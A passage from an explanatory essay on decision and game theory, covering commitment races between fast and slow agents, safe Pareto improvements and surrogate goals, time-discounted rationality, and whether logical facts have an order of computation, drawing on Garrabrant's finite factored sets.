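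Under the protocol, Bob submits a sealed decision to withdraw if Alice keeps her commitment. Alice, whose commitment becomes binding first, decides to keep hers. Bob's commitment is then void, and he swerves. He gets −20 instead of the −100 he would get by insisting on going straight. If Alice had withdrawn, he would still have gone straight and gotten 10. He also can't frighten her into withdrawing by insisting, because she won't see his decision until she has made her own.

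A fourth rule allows bargaining by permitting a later committer to let an earlier one make her decision depend on his. Bob might offer to stop his car, declare publicly that Alice is the braver driver and pay her 1, provided that she stops too. Alice would then get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would get −1 instead of −20. Without the rule, Alice couldn't safely accept, because Bob might go straight after she withdrew.

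A commenter objected that whoever commits first would prefer a commitment that can't be undone. Another replied that Alice loses nothing, since her commitment becomes binding before Bob's and his decision can't affect hers. The option to withdraw helps Bob, who committed only because the news about Alice hadn't reached him. The first commenter answered that slow news and side payments both change the standard problem and would be clearer if handled separately. This seems right, but slow news causes collisions often enough to be worth solving.

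A larger problem is that the protocol still lets agents race at the first stage, where Alice's one-second lead makes the difference between getting 10 and getting −20. The rules prevent races at later stages, such as to finalize decisions, but they make the value of being first obvious. They would also fail if agents could make convincing commitments elsewhere, or announce a decision publicly and pay a trusted third party to submit it under seal.

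### Making a clash less costly

Another approach is to assume that some demands will clash and try to limit the damage. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches worst-case risks from advanced AI, published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*.

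In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents are negotiating over the values of an AI system that will succeed them. Agent A demands a 50% share whatever happens. Agent B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands total 130%, so B sets off the device. Now suppose each agent adds a clause to its program: if the other program has a similar clause and the demands clash, both will try to take over by ordinary means, without doomsday devices. Neither agent has reduced its demand or agreed to the other's idea of fairness, but both prefer the new outcome.

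For the clause to be safe, the fallback shouldn't reward greed. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, agents will each choose a fallback that leaves neither worse off than if it had given in completely. In the canal example, the upstream farm demands 60 hours and the downstream farm demands 45, and without a fallback they lose all 90 hours. The upstream farm would have got 45 hours by giving in, and the downstream farm would have got 30. The fallback gives them these amounts, so they use 75 hours and waste only 15.

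Offering a fallback could encourage higher demands. The upstream farm might now demand 80 hours. If the downstream farm accepts, the upstream farm gains 20 hours. If the downstream farm refuses, the upstream farm still gets 45, and the downstream farm's fallback falls to 10. DiGiovanni's solution is to offer the fallback only to a counterpart that makes the same demand it would have made if you had not taken part. A farm that raised its demand to exploit the fallback would then lose it. But each side must check what the other would have demanded in a situation that never arose, which means working out a program's output on an input it didn't receive. This may be hard if agents base their demands on rough impressions of each other.

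One possible way around this is a surrogate goal. Suppose an agent cares about its greenhouse and builds a successor that also doesn't want anyone to smash a certain worthless vase. The successor is as likely to give in to a threat against the vase as to one against the greenhouse. If the vase is slightly easier to smash, a rival will threaten the vase, and if bargaining fails, the agent loses only the vase. A rival could check that the successor has this goal without working out every demand it might have made.

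The order of commitments matters here too. The 2024 results assume that agents commit without knowing about each other's commitments. DiGiovanni reports that the main argument seems to hold without this assumption but still needs checking. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, someone who knows that any threats will target the surrogate goal might set the agent's demands recklessly high. A fallback clause can't help an agent against a rival that has already committed to fight without such a clause in its own program.

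DiGiovanni points out that if an agent promised to drop its demand when it discovered a clash, a rival who could see this promise would exploit it by demanding more. Each agent might therefore prefer to keep its demand unconditional. Safe Pareto improvements avoid this problem by changing what happens after a clash without changing the demands.

### Putting a price on thinking time

*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) lowers an agent's payoff the longer it computes, whereas the responses so far take the agent's computing power as given. In the paper's model, a player who takes t steps to choose has its payoff multiplied by (1 − δ)ᵗ, where δ is a small number that is smaller for players with faster computers.

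For example, suppose each player's payoff halves with every second of computing. One player's computer performs a million operations a second and the other's performs a trillion. A calculation of ten million operations takes the first player ten seconds and leaves it with less than a thousandth of its payoff. The second player finishes in a hundred-thousandth of a second and loses less than a thousandth of a percent of its payoff.

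Fortnow and Santhanam apply the model to a game in which Alice sends Bob a whole number and Bob tries to find its prime factors. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. Ordinary game theory predicts that Bob will always win, because every number has a factorization that he could in principle find. In the new model, Bob always wins if factoring is easy. If factoring is hard, there is also an equilibrium in which Alice sends a long random number and Bob gives up at once. He could still find the factors, but by then his prize would be worth almost nothing. This holds as long as Bob's computer is faster than Alice's by no more than a fixed power.

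Alice moves first and wins because her move takes little computation to make but a lot to analyze. In Chicken, by contrast, a driver who commits wants the other driver to recognize her commitment easily. Whether a fast agent should fear a rival's early move therefore depends partly on whether the rival wants the agent to understand it.

Penalizing thinking time can also make a commitment race worse. Suppose that in the earlier game of Chicken, the time spent waiting and reading the other driver's code reduces a driver's payoff by 20%, while committing blindly takes no time. If the other driver commits with probability q, committing has an expected payoff of 4(1 − q) and waiting has one of 0.8 × (3 − q). These are equal when q is 1/2, so in the symmetric equilibrium each driver commits half the time. They crash in a quarter of their games, compared with one ninth when reading had no penalty,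 and each driver's expected payoff falls from about 2.67 to 2.

Another of Fortnow and Santhanam's games shows how agents can waste resources trying to outdo each other. Each player names a whole number, and whoever names the larger one wins the pot. The game has no equilibrium in ordinary game theory, because a player can always name a larger number. It has one in their model, but both players spend so long producing enormous numbers that the prize is worth almost nothing to either.

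The outcome is much better if the players can also read each other's programs. In Fortnow's version, the pot is $100, and each program names 1 if the other program is the expected one. Otherwise, it runs the other program and adds 1 to the number that program names. Two such programs split the pot, getting almost $50 each. A player who submits anything else gets nothing, because that program either loses or never finishes. Conditional commitments remove the incentive to outdo the other player here, but these players have an equal split to aim for, which the two farms don't.

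### What faster and slower parties should do

A slower party that wants to refuse greedy demands may not be able to work out why a faster rival made one, so it should base its refusals only on the size of the demand. This takes a single division and is easy for the rival to verify. The faster party may be able to tell whether a slower rival made its demand in ignorance, and will be tempted to yield if it did. It should choose its rule before it investigates, since an exception for ignorant rivals rewards ignorance. It should also keep the rule short, because the rule won't deter a slow rival that can't understand it.

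If the parties are trying to commit before they look, the faster one has more to avoid, because it could run the slower party's whole program in a moment. It should finish its own commitment before doing so, while its reasoning is still simple enough for the slower party to follow. The slower party can't simulate its rival, but it can guess roughly what the rival will claim. The slower party should make a moderate claim and include penalties that grow with the overlap between the claims, as in the pie example.

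In repeated play, the slower party can see only the faster party's early stages. The faster party should cooperate at those stages and use a rule that the slower party can see will stay the same later. The slower party can safely copy what it sees if the two will meet again. If they won't, the slower party should check for a short proof that the faster party won't defect at a stage it can't examine, and be more cautious if it can't find one.

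Under the delay protocol, the faster party will usually publish first and can keep its commitment, though it should listen to offers. The slower party should make its commitment conditional on the faster one's and use the delay to look for a trade that suits both. With safe Pareto improvements, each party should add a fallback clause before it learns what the other demands. This is more urgent for the slower party, which is more likely to find that its rival has already committed. If thinking takes a lot of computation, the slower party should prefer a fallback that it can check with little computation, such as a surrogate goal, to one that requires it to reconstruct what the faster party would have demanded.

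## Whether facts have a single order of computation

An agent controls the order of its own calculations, so it can choose a rule before it examines its rival. The ordering premise is that the facts themselves also have an order, set by when they become computable. If that order determines what an agent can influence, it shouldn't depend on which program or axioms someone uses. Running time seems the easiest to measure of the four meanings of "computed earlier", so we can test it first.

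### Why a single fact has no running time

If we rank each fact by how quickly the fastest program can output it, nearly all facts tie. For example, one of two one-line programs, one printing "odd" and the other "even", correctly states whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd. That program finishes immediately, whether or not we know which one it is. The same is true of a predictor's forecast, or of any other question with a short answer.

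Computer scientists avoid this problem by studying infinite families of questions, such as whether the nth digit of pi is odd, for each n. No finite list of stored answers covers the whole family, so a program has to compute the rest. Some families need more time than others whatever program you use. But these results describe how running time grows with n, and a program could store its first trillion answers without changing that growth. An agent in Newcomb's problem cares about one forecast and one choice, and growth rates don't determine which of the two becomes computable first.

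To rank individual facts by order of computation, we have to specify a procedure for computing them. A particular agent running particular programs computes facts in a definite order, but another agent may compute the same facts in the opposite order without making a mistake.

Pi itself provides an example. The usual methods work out its digits from left to right. In 1997 David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe published a formula that can skip ahead in base 16 (hexadecimal), in which π is the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of

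(1/16ᵏ) × (4/(8k + 1) − 2/(8k + 4) − 1/(8k + 5) − 1/(8k + 6)).

Multiplying by 16ⁿ moves the digits you want to just after the point, so you need only the fractional part of each term. You can get this by replacing each power of 16 with its remainder after division by the term's divisor. When k is 1, for instance, one of the divisors is 9. Since 16³ = 4,096 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, 16¹⁰⁰⁰ leaves the same remainder as 16, which is 7, and you never have to write out the more than 1,200 digits of 16¹⁰⁰⁰.

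An agent with this formula can learn the billionth hexadecimal digit before the tenth, while an agent working from left to right can't. A digit's position in pi therefore doesn't fix its position in the order of computation. Distant digits still take longer, because the nth hexadecimal digit needs about n terms of the formula. The 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit, which Oesterheld and colleagues used as an example of a hopeless calculation, would need about 2.5 × 10⁹⁹ terms.

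Even for infinite families, a problem may have no best possible running time. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some functions have no fastest program. For one such function, whenever a program takes t steps, another takes at most log₂ t steps on all but finitely many inputs. On large enough inputs, a program that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps could be replaced with one that takes 1,000, and that one with another that takes about 10. Blum constructed these functions specially, and there is no general method for finding the faster programs. An agent can still rank facts by its own program, because each program has a definite running time, but the theorem is a problem for anyone who wants a ranking that holds for all programs.

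Ordering facts by proof length has a similar problem, because the length depends on the axioms. Kurt Gödel observed in 1936 that stronger axioms can make some proofs enormously shorter. For example, take the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If Peano arithmetic had such a proof, it would also prove the sentence false, since the proof can be checked line by line, and so it would be inconsistent. Adding the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent therefore allows a fairly short proof of the sentence. Peano arithmetic can also prove the sentence without that axiom, by checking every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, but that proof must have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols because the sentence is true.

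Compare this sentence with the result of some long calculation that takes 10²⁰ symbols to prove, with or without the extra axiom:

| Fact | Shortest proof in Peano arithmetic | Shortest proof with the extra axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the calculation | 10²⁰ symbols | 10²⁰ symbols |
| Gödel's kind of sentence | At least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols | Far fewer than 10²⁰ symbols |

The calculation comes first for one reasoner and second for the other. They don't disagree about what is true, and each set of axioms gives its own definite order.

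### When each agent is later than the other

A reply under *Logical Time* defends the term by arguing that logical truth is timeless but any logical system must have a proof ordering. This is right for one system, but two agents with different systems have two orderings. In Demski's example, the predictor has stronger axioms than the agent, but the agent can search arbitrarily long proofs using an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Logical time therefore has two dimensions, because the agent is later in proof length and the predictor is later in axiom strength.

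Suppose the agent can check proofs of up to a billion symbols from weak axioms, and the predictor can check proofs of up to a thousand symbols from strong ones. Each can prove things that the other can't. Each may therefore be able to use the other's output, as in the proof-based version of Agent Simulates Predictor, in which case each is logically later than the other.

Demski finds the same loop in ordinary game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, each player responds best to the other's move, as if each could wait to see it. Demski leaves open whether logical time can loop or whether this is a flaw in the models. Either way, the order view gives an agent little guidance when there is a loop. In Chicken, for example, if each driver holds the other's choice fixed, the rule allows either one to go straight while the other swerves.

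Demski argues that logical induction merges the two dimensions, running time and the strength of the axioms. A logical inductor that is given only the theorems of Peano arithmetic can still include a trader that bets according to set theory. When Peano arithmetic eventually proves what set theory proved long before, that trader makes money and gains influence over prices. The inductor therefore learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove, so extra running time has much the same effect as stronger axioms. The risks are also similar, since an inductor's early forecast can be wrong and a stronger set of axioms can be inconsistent. Demski thinks people easily forget the second risk.

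The merger seems right for a single inductor in the long run, but it doesn't give different inductors the same order. Suppose one inductor initially gives half its money to the trader that uses set theory, while another gives that trader a billionth and may give more to a trader that is good at long calculations. Both can meet the definition of a logical inductor, and both will eventually settle every theorem. But on day 1,000, the first might have settled only the Gödel sentence and the second only the calculation.

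A reasoner with more computing power also may not know everything a weaker one knows. In the second obstacle Garrabrant describes, the predictor is much more powerful than the agent but lacks one bit that the agent knows, so neither is simply later than the other in the order of computation.

A defender of the order view could reply that only the deciding agent's order matters, since that agent is the one comparing options. This is reasonable as advice about what to treat as fixed, but much less plausible as a claim about influence. If you discover a faster way to compute a predictor's forecast, you may learn it before choosing when you otherwise wouldn't have. The predictor still did the same calculation about you, so it would be strange if your discovery had made the forecast independent of your policy.

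### Changing one digit of pi

An agent that supposes a fact is different also runs into trouble because there are many routes to the fact. *Doubts about Updatelessness* makes this objection using a universal inductor, a version of a logical inductor that sees no theorems and assigns probabilities to infinite strings of 0s and 1s. Conditioned on the axioms of arithmetic, it behaves like a logical inductor for arithmetic. But it can also learn pi without the axioms. Given enough binary digits of pi, it eventually becomes confident of the true continuation, because a short program generates pi, whereas a string that follows pi for a billion places and then departs from it usually takes longer to describe.

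Suppose a counterfactual mugger asks for $1 if a distant binary digit is 0, and gives $2 if the digit is 1 and the agent would have paid. An inductor that has run long enough to know the digit can choose its policy accordingly. If the digit is 1, it adopts a policy of paying, which costs almost nothing because it is confident that nobody will ask. If the digit is 0, it refuses. It averages $1 over the two cases, while an agent that always pays averages $0.50.

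A commenter fairly objected that the mugging is supposed to concern a question the agent can't answer in advance. But the example also raises the question of what the predictor imagines when it supposes that the digit is 0. The inductor's trick works only if the counterpart the predictor imagines still believes that the digit is 1. If the digit were 0, the counterpart's calculations would presumably give a different result too.

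To change a digit of pi, the predictor would have to change every computation the inductor could use to find it, which is hard. Some of the inductor's traders compute pi by well-known methods and others by methods that nobody has invented yet. Some work on encrypted numbers, make random estimates, or check themselves for tampering. Others read the digit from prices that encode it. Changing one hexadecimal digit would also mean changing the remainders in Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe's formula, and with them ordinary facts about division. The predictor would have to keep altering connected facts until it had altered all of mathematics. Nesov replies that a distant digit has little to do with most of what you know, but this reply seems weaker for a reasoner that can find the digit in so many ways.

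The predictor could instead alter only the most obvious calculations of the digit and leave the rest alone. Suppose the digit is really 1, and the predictor does this to two inductors that both know it:

| | Inductor A | Inductor B |
|---|---|---|
| How most of its money computes the digit | By obscure methods that the predictor misses | By obvious methods that the predictor alters |
| What it believes in the predictor's imagined case | The digit is 1 | The digit is 0 |
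| Does it pay there? | Yes, because a policy of paying seems almost free | No, because paying seems a sure loss |
| What it receives in reality | $2 | Nothing |

The inductors know the same fact and may have settled it on the same day, so their place in logical time can't explain the different payoffs. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem is unfair and that clean counterlogicals don't exist. On this view, such problems are about controlling the computation that the predictor runs, not about caring what happens in mathematically impossible worlds.

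A defender can answer that the predictor doesn't have to imagine different mathematics. One commenter describes a version in which everyone starts with only 10⁵ steps of computation, too few to learn anything about whether the ten-billionth digit of pi is odd. At this stage, the predictor estimates how likely you are to pay if the digit is odd. Later, everyone has 10¹⁰⁰ steps and can compute the digit. If it is odd, you choose whether to pay $1. If it is even, you receive $10 with the probability the predictor estimated. At the early stage, an agent that is sure to pay expects 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50.

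This seems a good answer to the objection that the problem makes no sense, because the predictor uses an ordinary conditional probability about something it doesn't yet know. But the commenter has to stipulate that everyone learns the digit between the same two times. The example also favors paying, so an agent shouldn't hold the digit fixed even when everyone agrees about the order.

Another fallback is policy selection, which relies on the stages of a single inductor. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski doubts that policy selection will provide the insights we would want from a real solution. It gives the agent a usable order but doesn't explain why that order is the right one.

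### Ordering facts by what determines them

Running time and proof length depend on the method used, so a better order might be one that doesn't depend on method. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) proposes ordering facts by what determines them. A finite factored set is a finite set of possibilities together with some basic questions, called factors. Each combination of answers to these questions picks out exactly one possibility. The history of any question is the smallest set of factors whose answers determine its answer. One question comes before another if its history is contained in the other's, and two questions are orthogonal if their histories don't overlap.

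Garrabrant, in *Finite Factored Sets*, gives an example with four possibilities: 00, 01, 10 and 11. We can imagine that a coin determines the first bit and a spinner determines whether the second bit matches it:

| Question | History |
|---|---|
| What is the first bit? | Coin |
| Do the bits match? | Spinner |
| What is the second bit? | Coin and spinner |

The first bit comes before the second because the first bit's history is part of the second bit's history. Neither the first bit nor the match comes before the other.

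Someone who saw only the results could work out that the first bit came before the second. Suppose 00, 01, 10 and 11 turn up 30%, 10%, 15% and 45% of the time. The bits match 75% of the time whether the first bit is 0 or 1, so the match is independent of the first bit. If this independence isn't a coincidence, the match's history doesn't overlap the first bit's. The second bit and the match together determine the first bit, so the first bit's history must lie entirely within the second bit's. The two bits' histories can't be equal. The two bits together determine the match, so if their histories were equal, the match's history would lie within the first bit's. Since those two histories don't overlap, the match's history would be empty and the match could never vary.

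Standard methods for inferring causes from correlations would test only whether the two bits are independent. The bits are dependent, but that alone doesn't show which comes first. Garrabrant's method can infer more because it also considers whether the bits match, a variable defined in terms of the other two.

The method assumes there are no numerical coincidences. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two fair coin tosses, where the first result is independent of whether the two results match, even though it helps determine whether they match. If the coins come up heads 51% of the time, this independence disappears. Such coincidences are a serious problem for logical facts, because a reasoner that can't compute two binary digits may assign each of the four combinations a probability of about one quarter. Garrabrant regards this as a major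 obstacle to inferring logical dependence from a logical inductor's prices.

If we do know the factors, the resulting order is stable, unlike the order given by running time. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that if you learn the factors one at a time, in any order, you never determine a later variable before an earlier one. For example, if you look at the spinner before the coin, you learn both bits at once, but you still don't learn the second bit first.

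Garrabrant's order also differs from the order in which a program computes facts. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die at each step according to the state of their neighbors. Garrabrant takes the starting cells as factors, so a cell at step 3 depends on a 7-by-7 block of starting cells. A program that simulates the grid step by step computes this cell before any cell at step 4 or 5. In Garrabrant's sense, it comes before a step-5 cell two columns away but is orthogonal to a step-4 cell ten columns away.

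### A coarse agent before a detailed one

Factored sets can also include descriptions of the same thing at different levels of detail. For example, the energies of all the particles in a gas determine its temperature, which is a coarser description. Garrabrant proves that a coarse description never comes later than a more detailed one of the same thing, since anything that determines the details also determines the coarse description.

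Causal graphs work badly when one variable is a simplified version of another. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a list of numbers, their average, and a measurement of the average with some random error. Once you know either the list or the average, the other adds no information about the measurement. The rules for reading independence from a graph then imply that the measurement is unrelated to both, which is false. This is a problem for any agent that wants to draw one dependence graph containing both itself and a simplified model of itself.

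In the AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant explains how coarse descriptions might remove loops from decision problems. An ordinary Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor doesn't need coarse descriptions, because its apparent loop comes only from confusing logical time with physical time. What you do is one logical fact, which helps determine both how the predictor fills the box and which boxes you take.

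An actual loop seems to appear when you can partly simulate the predictor and see its prediction about you. Although you can't simulate your own computation in full detail, because the simulation would have to fit inside that computation, you can work with abstract facts about yourself, such as a proof of what you will do. Garrabrant treats these facts as a coarse description of you, and your full computation as a more detailed one.

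We can apply this to Agent Simulates Predictor. Suppose your policy is either to one-box or to two-box whatever forecast you find. The predictor uses a shortcut that usually identifies your policy but sometimes fails, and you trace its whole program before acting. Take as factors your policy, whether the shortcut works, and the remaining details of how you think:

| Description | What determines it |
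|---|---|
| Coarse agent: your policy | Policy |
| Predictor's forecast | Policy and shortcut |
| Detailed agent: everything you compute | Policy, shortcut and remaining details |

The coarse agent comes before the forecast, which comes before the detailed agent. The predictor can therefore respond to you and also provide something you later read, without a loop. If you hadn't traced the predictor's program, your computation wouldn't depend on whether the shortcut worked, and neither the forecast nor the detailed agent would come before the other.

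### Whether this rescues the order view

Garrabrant's order gives the ordering premise a precise meaning, as long as we accept that some facts have no order between them. It doesn't support the independence premise. In the table above, the forecast comes before the detailed agent but still depends on the policy. More generally, if a question with a nonempty history comes before another, the two share at least one factor, so they fail the condition for independence, which is orthogonality.

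Whether an agent can change its choice while holding an earlier fact fixed depends on which factor it changes. If you chose the second bit by setting the spinner, you could change that bit without affecting the coin, so it would make sense to hold the first bit fixed. In Agent Simulates Predictor, you can change the remaining details of how you think without affecting the forecast, but those details don't determine how many boxes you take. To suppose that you take a different number, you have to suppose a different policy, and the forecast may change with it.

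Garrabrant also uses factored sets to say when an agent can safely assume that an observation is true. The agent's choice must be orthogonal to whether the observation is true, and if the observation were false, the choice must make no difference to anything the agent cares about. Newcomb's problem with a visible box violates the first condition, because the choice helps determine what is in the box. Counterfactual mugging violates the second, because the choice affects the payoff in the case that didn't happen. A comment under *Two Types of Updatelessness* draws a similar contrast. The agent in a counterfactual mugging exists whatever it does, whereas the agent in Agent Simulates Predictor can rule out the situation it is in by acting differently.

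Neither condition refers to when the agent computed anything. Garrabrant's framework therefore replaces the order view with an account of dependence, but keeps the language of time. This seems like an improvement, because a fast agent and a slow one get the same answer if they agree about the possibilities and the factors.

Agents may not agree on the order of computation when the facts are logical. Garrabrant lists inferring logical causality from logical induction as future work. One difficulty is that arithmetic has infinitely many sentences, and a fact's history, the smallest set of factors that determines it, can fail to exist when there are infinitely many factors. For example, Garrabrant told AXRP that you can find out whether an infinite string has finitely many 1s from any tail of the string, however late it starts, so no smallest set of digits determines the answer.

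A more basic difficulty is deciding which possibilities to list. Every logical fact has only one value, so a list that includes others must reflect some reasoner's uncertainty. Before you trace the predictor's program, your list includes cases where the box is full and cases where it is empty, and the forecast depends on your policy. After you trace it, you could cross out every case but the real one. The forecast would then have an empty history, which makes it orthogonal to everything, including your choice. The later list would give the order view's answer and the earlier one the updateless answer, and the mathematics of factored sets doesn't determine which list you should use.
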